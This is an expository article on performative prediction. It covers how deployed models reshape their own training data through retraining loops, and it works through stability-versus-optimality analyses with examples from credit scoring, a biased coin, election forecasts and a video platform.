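# Performative prediction and feedback loops between retrained models and their environments

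## How a deployed model changes the data it learns from

Performative prediction is prediction in which deploying a model changes the data it is meant to predict. A model is a formula that a computer fits to past cases, such as old loans and whether they were repaid. Deploying it means starting to use its predictions on new cases. The standard theory of machine learning assumes that old and new cases come from one fixed source, which the model cannot affect. This assumption does little harm in weather forecasting, but it is much less reliable for predictions about people, because their behavior can change when they read the predictions or when banks, schools and websites act on them.

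The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*). A performative utterance does something instead of describing something, as when saying "I promise" makes a promise. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) applied the word to predictive models and built a mathematical theory around it.

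### One turn of the loop

Take a bank that has for years charged all its borrowers the same interest rate. It trains a model on its old loans, and the model puts a certain group of applicants at a 10 per cent risk of default. The bank deploys the model and, to cover the losses it now expects, charges that group a higher rate. The borrowers accept. Some who would have managed the old payments cannot manage the new ones, so 12 in every 100 default instead of 10. The bank records the defaults. A year later it retrains, which means that it fits a new model to the new records, and the new model puts the group's risk at 12 per cent. The bank raises the rate again. (The figures are invented, but the mechanism is the one with which Perdomo and colleagues introduce the subject.)

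Although no one made a mistake, the estimate of 10 per cent was right only for loans at the old rate and too low for loans at the higher rate the bank set in response. Retraining raises the estimate, which leads the bank to raise the rate again, and defaults rise with it. Whether these successive rises die away or build on each other depends on how strongly defaults respond to the prediction, which this example does not specify.

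In control engineering, a controller acts on a system called the plant. Here the plant is the borrowers, and the controller is the model together with the rule that turns its scores into interest rates. When the bank retrains the model, it installs a new controller and also changes the plant, because the new interest rates change how often borrowers default.

### Three channels from model to data

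The higher interest rate affects the outcome by making default more likely. Kehrenberg and colleagues distinguish this from a second effect: customers who learn how the bank scores them may change the features used in the score, such as their payment pattern, to look safer. The link between payment pattern and repayment in the old records then weakens or breaks. Similarly, a family might buy more books after hearing that a model of student success counts the books in the home. Kehrenberg and colleagues consider the customers' adaptation harder to fix. The bank could in principle handle the interest-rate effect by predicting default at each possible rate, but it could not use the same method to predict how people will rearrange their finances.

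A model can also shape the data without changing anyone. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of feedback loops, gives the example of a bank that uses predictions to approve or refuse loan applications. The bank's later records show repayment only for the loans it approved. Refused applicants leave no repayment history, so a bank that refuses a whole group by mistake never collects the evidence of its mistake, however many loans it makes to everyone else. This report calls this channel selective observation. It needs a different remedy from the other two channels because the borrowers have not changed and only the records are incomplete. One lender may face all three at once.

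### Direction of the feedback, and drift from outside

Feedback like the bank's is self-fulfilling, because acting on the prediction makes it more true. For example, if a video site expects visitors to like a video, it displays the video prominently, and more of them watch it. Other feedback is self-negating. If a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and fill it. The video and navigation examples come from *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023). *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) adds that the strength of the feedback varies from case to case as much as its direction does.

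Neither direction is good or bad in itself. Some American school districts predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and then spend extra money and effort on them. When this help works, the pupils graduate and the predictions turn out wrong, as the district intended. Someone who judged the model by how often its warnings came true would count each of these pupils as an error.

Data also drift for reasons unrelated to the model. A recession, for example, raises loan defaults regardless of how interest rates were set. Concept drift is the general term for a changing relation between cases and outcomes, and Perdomo and colleagues note that it covers far more than performativity. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish exogenous drift, which has outside causes, from endogenous drift, which the model's own deployment causes. In a hospital, the aging of the patient population is exogenous drift. A system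 for sorting incoming patients may cause endogenous drift by changing which patients arrive and when.

Changes in the data that a model causes can look the same in last year's records as changes that would have happened anyway, such as an ageing population, and the usual response to both is to retrain. Retraining brings the model up to date with an outside change. When the model caused the change, however, retraining changes the data again and prompts another retraining. This process may settle on a model that fits the data it produces. Perdomo and colleagues propose treating retraining as a search for this equilibrium, whereas practitioners tend to see it as a chore.

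### Public forecasts, 1928 to 1954

Economists were arguing about such equilibria long before anyone retrained a model. Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped to found game theory, spent time at Harvard in the 1920s and was unimpressed by its well-known business forecasts. In a 1928 book, he argued that such forecasting was impossible in principle because any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure". Friedman (2014), in *Fortune Tellers*, a history of the early forecasters, recounts Morgenstern's analogy, in which Sherlock Holmes tries to guess what Professor Moriarty will do, Moriarty tries to guess what Holmes will guess, and so on without end. The problem would be worse in an economy, which has many more than two players.

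Morgenstern was thinking of forecasts that defeat themselves, whereas Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, discussed predictions that come true because people act on them. In Merton's parable, a rumour spreads in 1932 that a sound bank is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, and by the next day the bank is insolvent. Merton contrasted this with predicting the return of Halley's comet, which has no effect on the comet's orbit. Merton worried most that the prophet could cite the bank's collapse as proof of having been right all along.

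Merton applied the idea mainly to race. White trade unionists in America kept Black workers out of their unions on the ground that they were strikebreakers. Shut out of union jobs, many Black workers had few options except to work for employers whose regular staff were on strike, which gave the unionists evidence for their belief. As evidence that the exclusion came first, Merton noted that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared in industries where the unions had since admitted Black workers. This loose historical comparison doesn't control for other differences between industries, but it is the right kind of test for whether a belief is producing its own evidence, because it examines what happens where people stop acting on that belief.

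Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) and, separately, Herbert Simon in the same year used mathematics to ask whether any published forecast could still come true once it had affected the outcome. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani, considered market prices, while Simon considered election forecasts. Suppose a candidate's supporters stay at home when victory looks safe, so that the candidate's share of the vote is 72 per cent minus a fifth of the share the forecasters announce. A forecast of 70 per cent would produce a vote of 58 per cent, but a forecast of 60 per cent would come true.

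Such a number exists whenever the outcome is bounded and responds continuously to the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain why by drawing a curve in a square. The horizontal axis shows the announced share, from 0 to 100 per cent, the vertical axis shows the resulting share, and the two are equal along the diagonal. The curve of results starts at the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends at the right edge, on or below it. Because the curve can be drawn without lifting the pencil or leaving the square, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and a forecast at that point comes true.

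Even if a correct forecast exists, the forecaster still has to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster in this argument must know the entire reaction curve, including how far the public will believe the announcement. In a richer setting, a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. The pencil argument also fails when the reaction curve is not continuous. For example, if the candidate wins 60 per cent whenever the forecast is below 50 and 40 per cent otherwise, no forecast can come true.

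*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) avoids this last difficulty by letting the forecaster randomise. If the forecaster announces 49 per cent half of the time and 51 per cent the other half, the average forecast and the average result are both 50 per cent. More generally, the forecaster chooses in advance a collection of tests, each comparing forecasts with outcomes for some type of case, and an efficient procedure finds a randomised predictor that passes all of them up to a small error. The procedure learns from the outcomes that follow its own announcements, so the forecaster need not know the reaction curve, and the curve may be discontinuous. The result covers only predictions that change outcomes, not those that change features. On this reading, Morgenstern was wrong about what is possible. Perdomo also shows that a forecast can be accurate in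 this sense and still be very bad.

### The biased coin

Every toss of the coin comes with a label X, which is either +1 or −1. Perdomo and colleagues let the chance of heads depend both on the label and on the model that someone has deployed to predict the toss. The model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, so it has a single parameter, the slope θ. The true chance of heads is

½ + (μ + bθ)X.

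The stable signal μ is the part of the outcome that does not depend on the deployed model. The feedback coefficient b is how much the outcome changes when the deployed prediction increases by one unit. If b is zero, this is an ordinary statistics problem and the best slope is μ. The feedback is self-fulfilling when b is positive and self-negating when b is negative.

The rule that turns a deployed slope θ into a coin with true slope μ + bθ is an example of a distribution map, which gives, for each model that someone might deploy, the data that would result from deploying it. The definition doesn't specify a mechanism, so it covers changed outcomes, adapted features and selective records. The basic theory assumes that the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before. Outside textbook examples, the person training the model usually does not know the map.

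Let μ and b both be 0.2. Before deployment, the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time when the label is +1, and a model fitted to those tosses has slope 0.2. Deploying it moves the true slope to 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.24. Retraining therefore gives 0.24, and the next round gives 0.248. Each step is a fifth of the one before, so the slope converges to μ/(1 − b) = 0.25. At that slope, the model predicts a 75 per cent chance of heads when the label is +1, which matches the actual frequency. Such a model is performatively stable, meaning that retraining on the data it produces would leave it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable model whenever the data depend weakly enough on the model and the error measure is suitably curved. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that under strong feedback, a single stable model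 may not exist or may be intractable to compute.

A stable model may not be the best one. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, a model's error on a toss is the squared difference between the outcome and the predicted probability of heads. A model's performative risk is its average error on the data that its own deployment produces. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all available models. For the coin, the optimum is at μ/(1 − 2b), or 0.333, well beyond the point where retraining stops.

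| Deployed slope | True slope it produces | Error from the coin's randomness | Error from missing the true slope | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (first fit) | 0.24 | 0.1924 | 0.0016 | 0.194 |
| 0.25 (stable) | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| 0.333 (optimal) | 0.267 | 0.1789 | 0.0044 | 0.183 |

The two middle columns of error explain the gap. A fair coin is the hardest to predict. Because the feedback is self-fulfilling, a more extreme prediction makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict, but the prediction then overshoots the coin's actual odds. Near the stable point, the error from overshooting is tiny because it is the square of a small miss, while the gain from a more predictable coin grows in direct proportion to the change in slope. Exaggeration therefore reduces the overall error until the slope reaches 0.333, where the model predicts 83 per cent heads for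 the label +1 and the coin lands heads 77 per cent of the time.

A model with slope θ on a coin with true slope s has average error ¼ − 2sθ + θ². Retraining treats s as a fixed number taken from the latest data, so the minimum is at θ = s. Performative risk replaces s with μ + bθ, which gives ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2b)θ², with its minimum at θ = μ/(1 − 2b). When b is negative, the exaggeration reverses. With b at −0.2, the retrained slopes go 0.2, 0.16, 0.168 and on towards 0.167, overshooting by less each time. The optimal slope is 0.143, smaller than the stable model's, because a larger slope would now push the coin towards fairness.

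Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the difference between stable and optimal models as one between learning, which means fitting current conditions well, and steering, which means moving conditions to where prediction is easier. On tosses produced under the stable model, the slope 0.333 has an error of 0.194, compared with the stable model's 0.1875. Its error falls to 0.183 only after it is deployed and the coin shifts, so the stable model's records would give no reason to switch. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that, in practice, one can check that a model is stable by refitting on the data it produces, but checking that it is optimal requires knowing how every rival would perform on the data that rival would produce.

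Optimal here means only that outcomes are as easy to predict as possible. A lender, for example, could reduce its prediction error by charging some borrowers such high rates that they would almost certainly default. This would lower the performative risk if the error measure considers only prediction accuracy, but Perdomo notes that a measure can also give weight to the outcome itself.

A stable forecast can still be a poor one. Suppose a coin lands heads with exactly the probability that a forecaster announces. If the forecaster announces 50 per cent, half the tosses come up heads, so the forecast is perfectly calibrated and retraining never changes it. Yet its average squared error is ¼, the worst that any announcement can produce with this coin. An announcement of 100 per cent would be just as well calibrated and would have no error at all.

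## A lender that retrains its credit model

Perdomo and colleagues developed their theory using the example of a bank whose applicants change their features to get a better score, for instance by closing a few credit lines. In this example, the interest rate plays no part, and the model doesn't affect who would repay. Each time the bank retrains the model, the feature weights change and applicants adjust to them.

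### The game between bank and applicants

Researchers call this problem strategic classification. Podimata's 2025 survey, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, traces it to Moritz Hardt and colleagues, who in 2016 set it up as a game between a bank and its applicants. The bank first announces its scoring rule. Each applicant sees the rule and decides how far to alter their features, and the bank then scores the altered features.

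In the version that Perdomo and colleagues simulated, the model gives each feature a weight, and a higher weighted total means a higher predicted risk of default. An applicant wants a low total, but moving a feature by m units carries a penalty of m²/(2ε), which grows faster than the change itself and is smaller when ε is larger. Each further small change adds to the penalty at a rate of m/ε per unit and lowers the total at a rate of θ, the feature's weight. The applicant stops where the two rates are equal, at m = εθ, so a feature that began at x ends at x − εθ. If ε is 0.1 and the weight on open credit lines is 0.5, every applicant lowers that feature by 0.05.

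This calculation assumes that applicants know the weights, as does most work in the field. Podimata considers this far from the truth, since people adapt to scoring rules but seldom know them in full. Podimata also distinguishes gaming from real improvement. Someone who opens extra credit cards to raise a credit score is no more likely to repay, but a student who studies harder to pass an admissions threshold becomes a better student. In the simulated bank, every change is gaming because the true outcomes stay the same. A real lender that treated every change as gaming could discourage applicants from changes that would have helped them repay.

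### Sensitivity, smoothness and strong convexity

Whether retraining settles depends partly on how far the data move when the model changes. The earth mover's distance measures this by treating the data from each model as a pile of earth. It is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it travels. A distribution map has sensitivity ε if replacing one model with another moves the data by at most ε times the distance between the two models' parameters. In the credit example, an applicant moves to x − εθ under one model and to x − εθ′ under the other. Every record therefore shifts by at most ε times the difference in weights, so the ε in the applicants' costs is also the sensitivity.

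It also depends on the loss, which is the penalty that training gives to each error. Training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss. If one plots the loss against the parameters, a strongly convex loss forms a bowl that is curved everywhere, and its slope rises by at least γ for each unit travelled. The smoothness constant L limits how fast the slope can change. Moving either the parameters or a data point by one unit changes the slope by at most L. (Perdomo and colleagues write β for L.)

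The bank can partly control γ through regularization, a penalty on large weights that adds curvature to its loss. It has much less control over ε, which depends on how easily applicants can change their features.

### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved that if ε is below γ/L, retraining converges to a single stable model wherever it starts. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to that model by at most εL/γ, a pattern that mathematicians call a linear rate. (In the coin example, the multiplier was the size of b.)

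If the ratio εL/γ is 0.5, ten rounds are enough to cut the distance to the stable model to a thousandth of its starting value. At 0.9 it can take 66 rounds, and at 0.99 nearly 700. A bank that retrained every quarter would need more than 16 years for 66 rounds, and the economy is unlikely to stay the same for that long. Kehrenberg and colleagues add that retraining reaches the stable model only in the limit, so in practice one stops when the updates fall below a chosen tolerance.

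The proof compares two models that the bank might deploy, A and B, which are a distance d apart. Retraining turns A into A′ and B into B′, which are a distance g apart. To show that g is smaller than d, the proof uses the slope of the average loss on the data that A produces, measured at B′ in the direction away from A′.

A′ minimizes the loss on A's data, so the slope there is zero. Strong convexity makes the slope rise by at least γ per unit of distance from A′, so at B′, a distance g away, it is at least γg.

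B′ minimizes the loss on B's data, so the slope of that loss at B′ is zero. (The full proof also covers the case where B′ lies at the edge of the permitted range.) The slope at B′ on A's data can differ from zero only because the two sets of data differ. They differ by at most εd, and each unit of difference changes the slope by at most L, so the slope on A's data is at most εLd.

Together these give γg ≤ εLd, or

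g ≤ (εL/γ)d.

Greater curvature keeps the successors of A and B closer together, and a larger shift in the data moves them further apart. When the ratio is below one, the effect of curvature is stronger, so the successors are closer together than A and B were. If B is a stable model, retraining leaves it where it is, so A must move closer to it in every round. There cannot be two stable models, because retraining would have to leave both in place and also bring them closer together. At least one exists by the Banach fixed-point theorem, a standard result that steps shrinking by a constant factor must lead to a fixed point.

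### Why each condition matters

Suppose a model is a single number θ between 0 and 1, which it predicts for everyone, and the loss is the squared error. Everyone's outcome is 0 if θ is at least ½, and 1 if θ is lower. If the bank deploys 1, all the outcomes are 0, so retraining gives 0. All the outcomes are then 1, so retraining gives 1 again. This cycle repeats forever, and no stable model exists. The loss meets every condition of the theorem, but the outcomes jump at ½, so no finite ε can limit how far the data move relative to a change in θ. Each model in the cycle has an error of 1, the largest possible, while a model that always predicted ½ would have an error of ¼.

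Retraining can also alternate between two models when the data hardly respond to the deployed model. Let θ lie between −1 and 1, let the outcome y equal εθ, and let the loss be Lyθ, where ε and L are positive. For any fixed nonzero y, the loss is a straight line in θ, so its minimum is at one end of the range. Deploying θ = 1 makes y slightly positive, which puts the minimum at −1. Deploying θ = −1 makes y slightly negative, which puts it back at 1. Retraining therefore alternates between 1 and −1, however small ε is. The model θ = 0 is stable, but retraining reaches it only by starting there.

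The problem here is that the loss is linear and has no curvature, so even a slight change in its slope can move the minimum from one end to the other. Adding a penalty of γθ²/2 fixes this. Each retrained model is then −(εL/γ) times the previous one. If εL/γ is ½, the sequence is 1, −½, ¼ and so on towards 0.

Retraining can also fail to converge when the loss is strongly convex but not smooth. Perdomo and colleagues constructed such a loss with a sharp corner, where the slope changes abruptly. With ε at 0.1 and enough weight on the part with the corner, retraining alternates between the parameter values 2 and −5.

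The threshold also cannot be raised. With squared error, L equals γ, so the theorem requires ε to be below 1. Let every outcome be 1 + εθ, where θ can be any number, and start from θ = 0. When ε is ½, retraining gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching a stable model at 2. When ε is 1, it gives 1, 2, 3 and so on without limit, and no stable model exists. When ε is 2, it gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, moving away from the stable model at −1.

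These examples prove that retraining can fail when a condition is missing, but several later papers have found other conditions under which it converges.

### Later refinements

Strong convexity is a serious restriction, because the loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) avoids this restriction by measuring sensitivity in terms of the model's predictions. Applicants care about their score, not the parameters that produced it, and common losses such as squared error are strongly convex in the prediction even when they are not convex in the parameters. With this change, retraining converges to a stable model, or to a small neighbourhood of one if the set of possible prediction functions is not convex.

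In exchange, Mofakhami and colleagues need a stricter measure of how far the data move, which requires any record that is possible under one model to be possible under the others. The simulated bank doesn't meet this requirement, because when all applicants shift their features by the same amount, their records land on values where there were none before. Mofakhami and colleagues used a different response, in which people the model is likely to reject get new values for some of their features, drawn from the original population.

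The condition also loosens when only part of the data responds to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that this multiplies the ratio by 1 − α, where α reflects the part that does not respond. If half the data does not respond, retraining can tolerate twice the sensitivity. A lender can also train on records from several earlier rounds instead of only the latest. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves that this converges on a broader class of problems, and can converge faster than is possible when retraining on the latest round alone.

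A simpler idea is to increase the regularization until γ exceeds εL. This always works in theory, but Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that it may eliminate the meaningful equilibria. In the bank's case, a heavy enough penalty would force all the weights close to zero, and the loop would settle on a model that gave good and bad risks nearly the same score.

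Anagnostides and colleagues also asked whether another procedure could find a stable model where retraining fails. If the parameters have a bounded range and the loss is convex, a stable model exists even above the threshold. But they proved that once εL/γ is slightly above 1, finding one is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, for which nobody knows an efficient method. This holds even when the loss is quadratic and the data shift in proportion to the parameters. It is a worst-case result for models with many parameters, so a particular lender's problem may still be easy. At a ratio of exactly 1, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) gives the first procedure that works from a finite number of records.

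### The credit simulation

Perdomo and colleagues tried retraining on a credit dataset from the machine-learning competition site Kaggle. They selected 18,357 records, 45 per cent of them defaults, to roughly balance the classes. The bank used logistic regression, which converts a weighted total of the features into a probability of default. Applicants could alter three of the ten features: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open, and how many real-estate loans they had. The other seven, such as age, stayed fixed.

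In each round, the bank fitted its model almost exactly to the altered records, and the applicants then responded to the new weights. According to the code, which is in the open-source simulation package WhyNot, applicants in the paper's version went back to their original features at the start of every round, so their changes did not accumulate.

The main experiment used values of 0.01, 1, 100 and 1,000 for ε. Retraining converged within a few rounds at small values and diverged at large ones. Only 0.01 satisfied the theorem's condition, because γ was about 0.054 with the regularization used and L was at least 2, which puts the threshold for ε no higher than 0.027.

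Retraining converged even when ε was far above γ/L. In a version with only two features, both of which applicants could alter, it reached a stable model close to the optimum at ε = 25, but oscillated at ε = 100. The theorem has to cover the worst data consistent with a given ε, L and γ, and these credit records were evidently far from the worst. Retraining may therefore still converge for a lender whose ε is above γ/L, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

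Perdomo and colleagues also tested a bank that takes a single small step towards a better model in each round instead of refitting completely. This procedure is guaranteed to converge only under a stricter condition, which none of the four values of ε satisfied. It still converged at small values of ε, but took many more rounds than complete refitting.

The experiments used real loan records but assumed that every applicant knew the model's weights and made the same change in response. That is a mild form of gaming, because it preserves the differences between applicants, so any given model would still rank them in the same order. In practice some people can rearrange their finances and others can't, which would change the order. The largest values of ε are also hard to take literally. The features were scaled so that one unit was one standard deviation, and at ε = 1,000 a weight of only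 0.01 would make every applicant move by ten standard deviations. The simulation is a good check on the mathematics, but it doesn't estimate ε for any actual lender.

It also treated the dataset as the entire population, whereas a real bank retrains on a sample. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining on samples brings the model close to the stable one and keeps it there if ε is below half the original threshold and each round supplies enough records. The number of records needed for this guarantee grows very quickly with the number of variables. With ten features and one outcome, halving the permitted distance from the stable model multiplies the number of records needed by about 2,000.

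### Stable models that perform badly

A stable model need not be optimal, as the coin showed, but Perdomo and colleagues proved that the parameters of the two are never further apart than

2L_zε/γ,

where L_z is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit.

Let D be the distance between the stable model and the optimal model. On the stable model's data, the optimal model's loss is higher than the stable model's by at least γD²/2, because the loss is strongly convex. Deploying the optimal model changes the data, which can lower its loss by at most L_zεD. Since the optimal model has the lowest performative risk, this reduction must be at least as large as the original gap. So γD²/2 ≤ L_zεD, and dividing both sides by γD/2 gives the bound D ≤ 2L_zε/γ.

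When ε and L_z are small, a stable model is therefore nearly optimal. But L_z can be so large that the bound covers every available model and so guarantees nothing. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, constructed an example in which retraining meets all the conditions of the convergence theorem and converges to the worst model available.

In their example, a model with parameter θ produces a data point at z = εθ, and the loss is γθ²/2 − Lθz. The first term grows with the size of θ, and the second lowers the loss when θ and z have the same sign. Let γ and L be 1, let ε be 0.75, and let θ range from −1 to 1. For a given z, the loss is lowest at θ = z, so each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75. The ratio εL/γ is 0.75, and retraining converges to 0. With z = 0.75θ, however, the performative risk is −0.25θ², which is highest at θ = 0 and lowest at −1 and 1.

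| Round | Deployed θ | Loss on the previous round's data | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | none | −0.250 |
| 1 | 0.75 | −0.281 | −0.141 |
| 2 | 0.563 | −0.158 | −0.079 |
| 3 | 0.422 | −0.089 | −0.044 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The starting model was already optimal, and every round of retraining increases the loss. In the first round, the bank sees that moving θ from 1 to 0.75 would lower its loss on the current data from −0.250 to −0.281. When it deploys the new model, the data shrink along with θ, and the loss rises to −0.141. The bank then sees another apparent improvement and repeats the mistake. Perdomo and colleagues' bound still holds, but here it equals 1.5, which is uninformative because no model in the range is more than 1 away from the stable one. Widening the range can make the gap in performance arbitrarily large.

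This happens whenever ε lies between γ/(2L) and γ/L in the example, so convergence alone is not evidence that a model is good. Miller and colleagues also give a less extreme case, in which a larger prediction makes the outcome more variable. Suppose the outcome averages 10 whatever the bank predicts, but its standard deviation is half the prediction. Retraining settles on 10, the average, no matter how strongly the prediction affects the spread. The optimal prediction is 8, which misses the average by 2 but reduces the variability enough to lower the average loss, measured as half the squared error, from 12.5 to 10.

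### Aiming for the optimum

Retraining uses only records that applicants have already submitted. To find the optimal model, the bank must also predict how applicants would respond to models it has not yet deployed. In game theory terms, the optimal model is the bank's best first move if it anticipates the applicants' reply, while a stable model is its best reply to how applicants already behave.

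Even a bank that knew exactly how applicants would respond might have trouble finding the optimum, because performative risk can have several local minima and a search that always moves downhill may stop at one that isn't the lowest. Miller and colleagues proved that the risk is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one, when ε is at most γ/(2L) (half the threshold for retraining) and the data satisfy a further condition. Roughly, a weighted average of two models must produce data that are no harder to predict than a mixture of the data from each.

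For some kinds of response, the risk is convex however strong the feedback is. For example, it is convex when a forecast of an election margin shifts the result by an amount proportional to the model's parameters and the loss is squared error. But Hardt and colleagues showed in 2016 that finding the best classifier against strategic applicants can be computationally intractable, and Anagnostides and colleagues have since proved that finding even a local optimum can be hard.

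The bank can learn how applicants respond by trial and error. It deploys slightly altered versions of its model, compares the resulting losses, and adjusts the model in the direction that seems better. This requires few assumptions but many records. The number needed to come within Δ of the lowest possible risk with d parameters grows roughly as d²/Δ². Miller and colleagues proposed a two-stage alternative for cases where the data shift in proportion to the parameters, as they do for the simulated applicants. The bank first deploys models with random weights and uses ordinary regression to estimate how much the features move for each unit of weight. It also deploys a model with all its weights at zero, to see the features applicants have when they gain nothing from changing them. It can then calculate the performative risk of any model without deploying it, and choose the best. The number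 of records this method needs grows as d/Δ. With ten parameters and a Δ of 0.01, and ignoring constant factors, the formulas give a million records for trial and error and a thousand for the two-stage method.

On the credit simulator, Miller and colleagues compared these methods with two forms of retraining that update the model in small steps as records arrive. At ε = 100, far above the range their theory covers, the two-stage method was only slightly less accurate than with almost no feedback. Retraining did not improve noticeably after about 10,000 records, and trial and error never reached a useful accuracy.

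Miller and colleagues also ran the simulator at ε = 0.0001, where both methods that aim for the optimum were clearly more accurate than retraining. The two-stage method needed a few thousand records, while trial and error was still improving after a million. They take the accuracy gap as further evidence that stable models perform worse than optimal ones. This seems doubtful, because at that value applicants change their features by only a ten-thousandth of the model's weights, which is probably too little to separate the stable model from the optimal one. It seems more likely that the retraining methods had not fully converged. In a separate test on artificial data with ε = 0.01, the same two forms of retraining came close to the optimum.

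The two-stage method did well on the simulator partly because the simulated applicants respond exactly as it assumes. A real lender would first have to establish that its applicants' features shift in proportion to the weights. It would also have to score real people with random weights to measure the shift. Miller and colleagues compare the methods by how many records each needs, which leaves out the bad loans and unjustified refusals that the experiment would cause.

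## A video platform whose predictions strongly affect viewing

The convergence theorem from the lender example requires ε to be below γ/L, so it does not cover strong feedback. A video site may well have strong feedback, because it predicts how long visitors will watch each video and displays those with high predictions prominently. Prominence may add more to a video's watch time than quality does. Hardt studies this case in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, using a model simple enough to solve exactly.

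Let f be the watch time that the site predicts for a video, in minutes, and let f* be the video's quality. Hardt assumes that visitors then watch it for an average of

a·f* + b·f

minutes. The stable signal is a·f*, where a is positive and sets how much quality matters. The feedback coefficient b works as it did for the coin. If b is 3, each extra minute of predicted watch time adds three minutes of actual watch time, because the site promotes the video more.

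### A penalty that slows the loop

In each round, the site fits new predictions to the latest watch times. It minimizes the squared error plus δ times the squared prediction, where δ is a regularization penalty that the site chooses. For a video with average watch time m, this means minimizing (f − m)² + δf². The slope of this expression, 2(f − m) + 2δf, is zero when f = m/(1 + δ). Under the old prediction, m was a·f* + b·f, so

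f_next = (a·f* + b·f)/(1 + δ).

The predictions stop changing at a·f*/(1 + δ − b), and each round multiplies the remaining distance to that point by b/(1 + δ). Retraining therefore converges from any starting point if |b| is below 1 + δ. The site can meet this condition for any b by choosing a large enough δ.

Let a and f* be 1, let b be 3, and start from a prediction of 1.

| Round | Prediction, no penalty | Actual watch time | Prediction, δ = 5 | Actual watch time |
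|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 13 | 0.667 | 3 |
| 2 | 13 | 40 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 40 | 121 | 0.417 | 2.25 |
| Limit | none | none | 0.333 | 2 |

Without a penalty, the predictions grow without limit. With the penalty δ set to 5, they approach 0.333. On a real site, even unpenalized predictions would eventually stop growing, because viewing time is limited and the linear formula must fail at some point.

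The penalized predictions are far too low. In the limit, the site predicts a third of a minute and visitors watch for two minutes. Actual viewing time is 1 + δ, or 6, times the prediction, and more retraining never corrects the error. The site can't multiply its predictions by 6 before deploying them, because it would then promote the videos more and the runaway growth would resume. It could use the uncorrected predictions for promotion and the corrected ones in its accounts.

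In return, if b is the same for all videos, every video's prediction ends up at the same multiple of its stable signal. The heavy penalty that Anagnostides and colleagues warned against shrinks the predictions here but keeps the videos in the same order, and that order may be all the site needs.

The argument also holds if the site changes how often people see each video. The best prediction for a video depends only on that video's own average watch time, so extra views of another video don't affect it. But every video must get some views, because no choice of δ can fix selective observation.

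### Finding b from two retrainings

The site can calculate b from three successive predictions. The stable signal is the same in both retrainings, so it cancels when one prediction is subtracted from the next. Each change in the prediction is therefore b/(1 + δ) times the change before it. In the penalized example, the first two changes are −0.333 and −0.167. The second is half the first, so b = ½ × (1 + δ) = 3.

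The retraining rule gives the stable signal as (1 + δ)·f_next − b·f, which here is 6 × 0.667 − 3 × 1 = 1. This calculation can't separate a from f*, but a site doesn't need to separate them just to rank its videos.

b can be measured before the loop settles. In the unpenalized example, the first two changes are 3 and 9, which also give a b of 3. Measuring early is better because Hardt's result is for exact averages, and near the limit the changes become so small that random variation in watch times could easily hide them.

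The calculation fails if the environment also drifts. If a school holiday raises the stable signal from 1 to 1.5 between the two retrainings, the second retraining gives (1.5 + 3 × 0.667)/6 = 0.583 instead of 0.5. The second change is then −0.083, a quarter of the first, so the site calculates a b of 1.5, half the true value. If the holiday raised the signal to 2, the second retraining would leave the prediction at 0.667, and the site would conclude that it had no feedback. Hardt shows that this problem is general. The ratio of successive changes does not isolate b unless the site knows something about how the signal and the feedback change over time.

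Drift disrupts convergence less than it disrupts measurement. If |b| stays below 1 + δ by a fixed margin, two sites that start with different models and face the same drift end up with the same predictions. If the drift is also seasonal, the predictions settle into a repeating cycle.

Hardt also points out that a site that knows b can skip the remaining rounds and go directly to the stable point of the unpenalized problem, a·f*/(1 − b). This is sensible when b is below 1. When b is 3, the formula gives videos of quality 1 and 0.8 watch times of −0.5 and −0.4. The first value is stable, since 1 + 3 × (−0.5) = −0.5, and so is the second, but negative watch times are meaningless, and the worse video would rank first. When b is above 1, the site should ignore this stable point and rank its videos by the stable signal it has calculated.

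### Does the better video rank first?

Hardt concludes that retraining preserves the ranking of the alternatives by their stable signal, but not the absolute numbers. In Hardt's example, a click depends 90 per cent on the site's display ranking and 10 per cent on the item's quality, and repeated retraining still eventually settles on quality. In the formula, a is 0.1 and b is 0.9, so retraining converges even without a penalty, to 0.1f*/(1 − 0.9) = f*. Convergence is slow, taking 22 rounds to remove nine tenths of the starting error.

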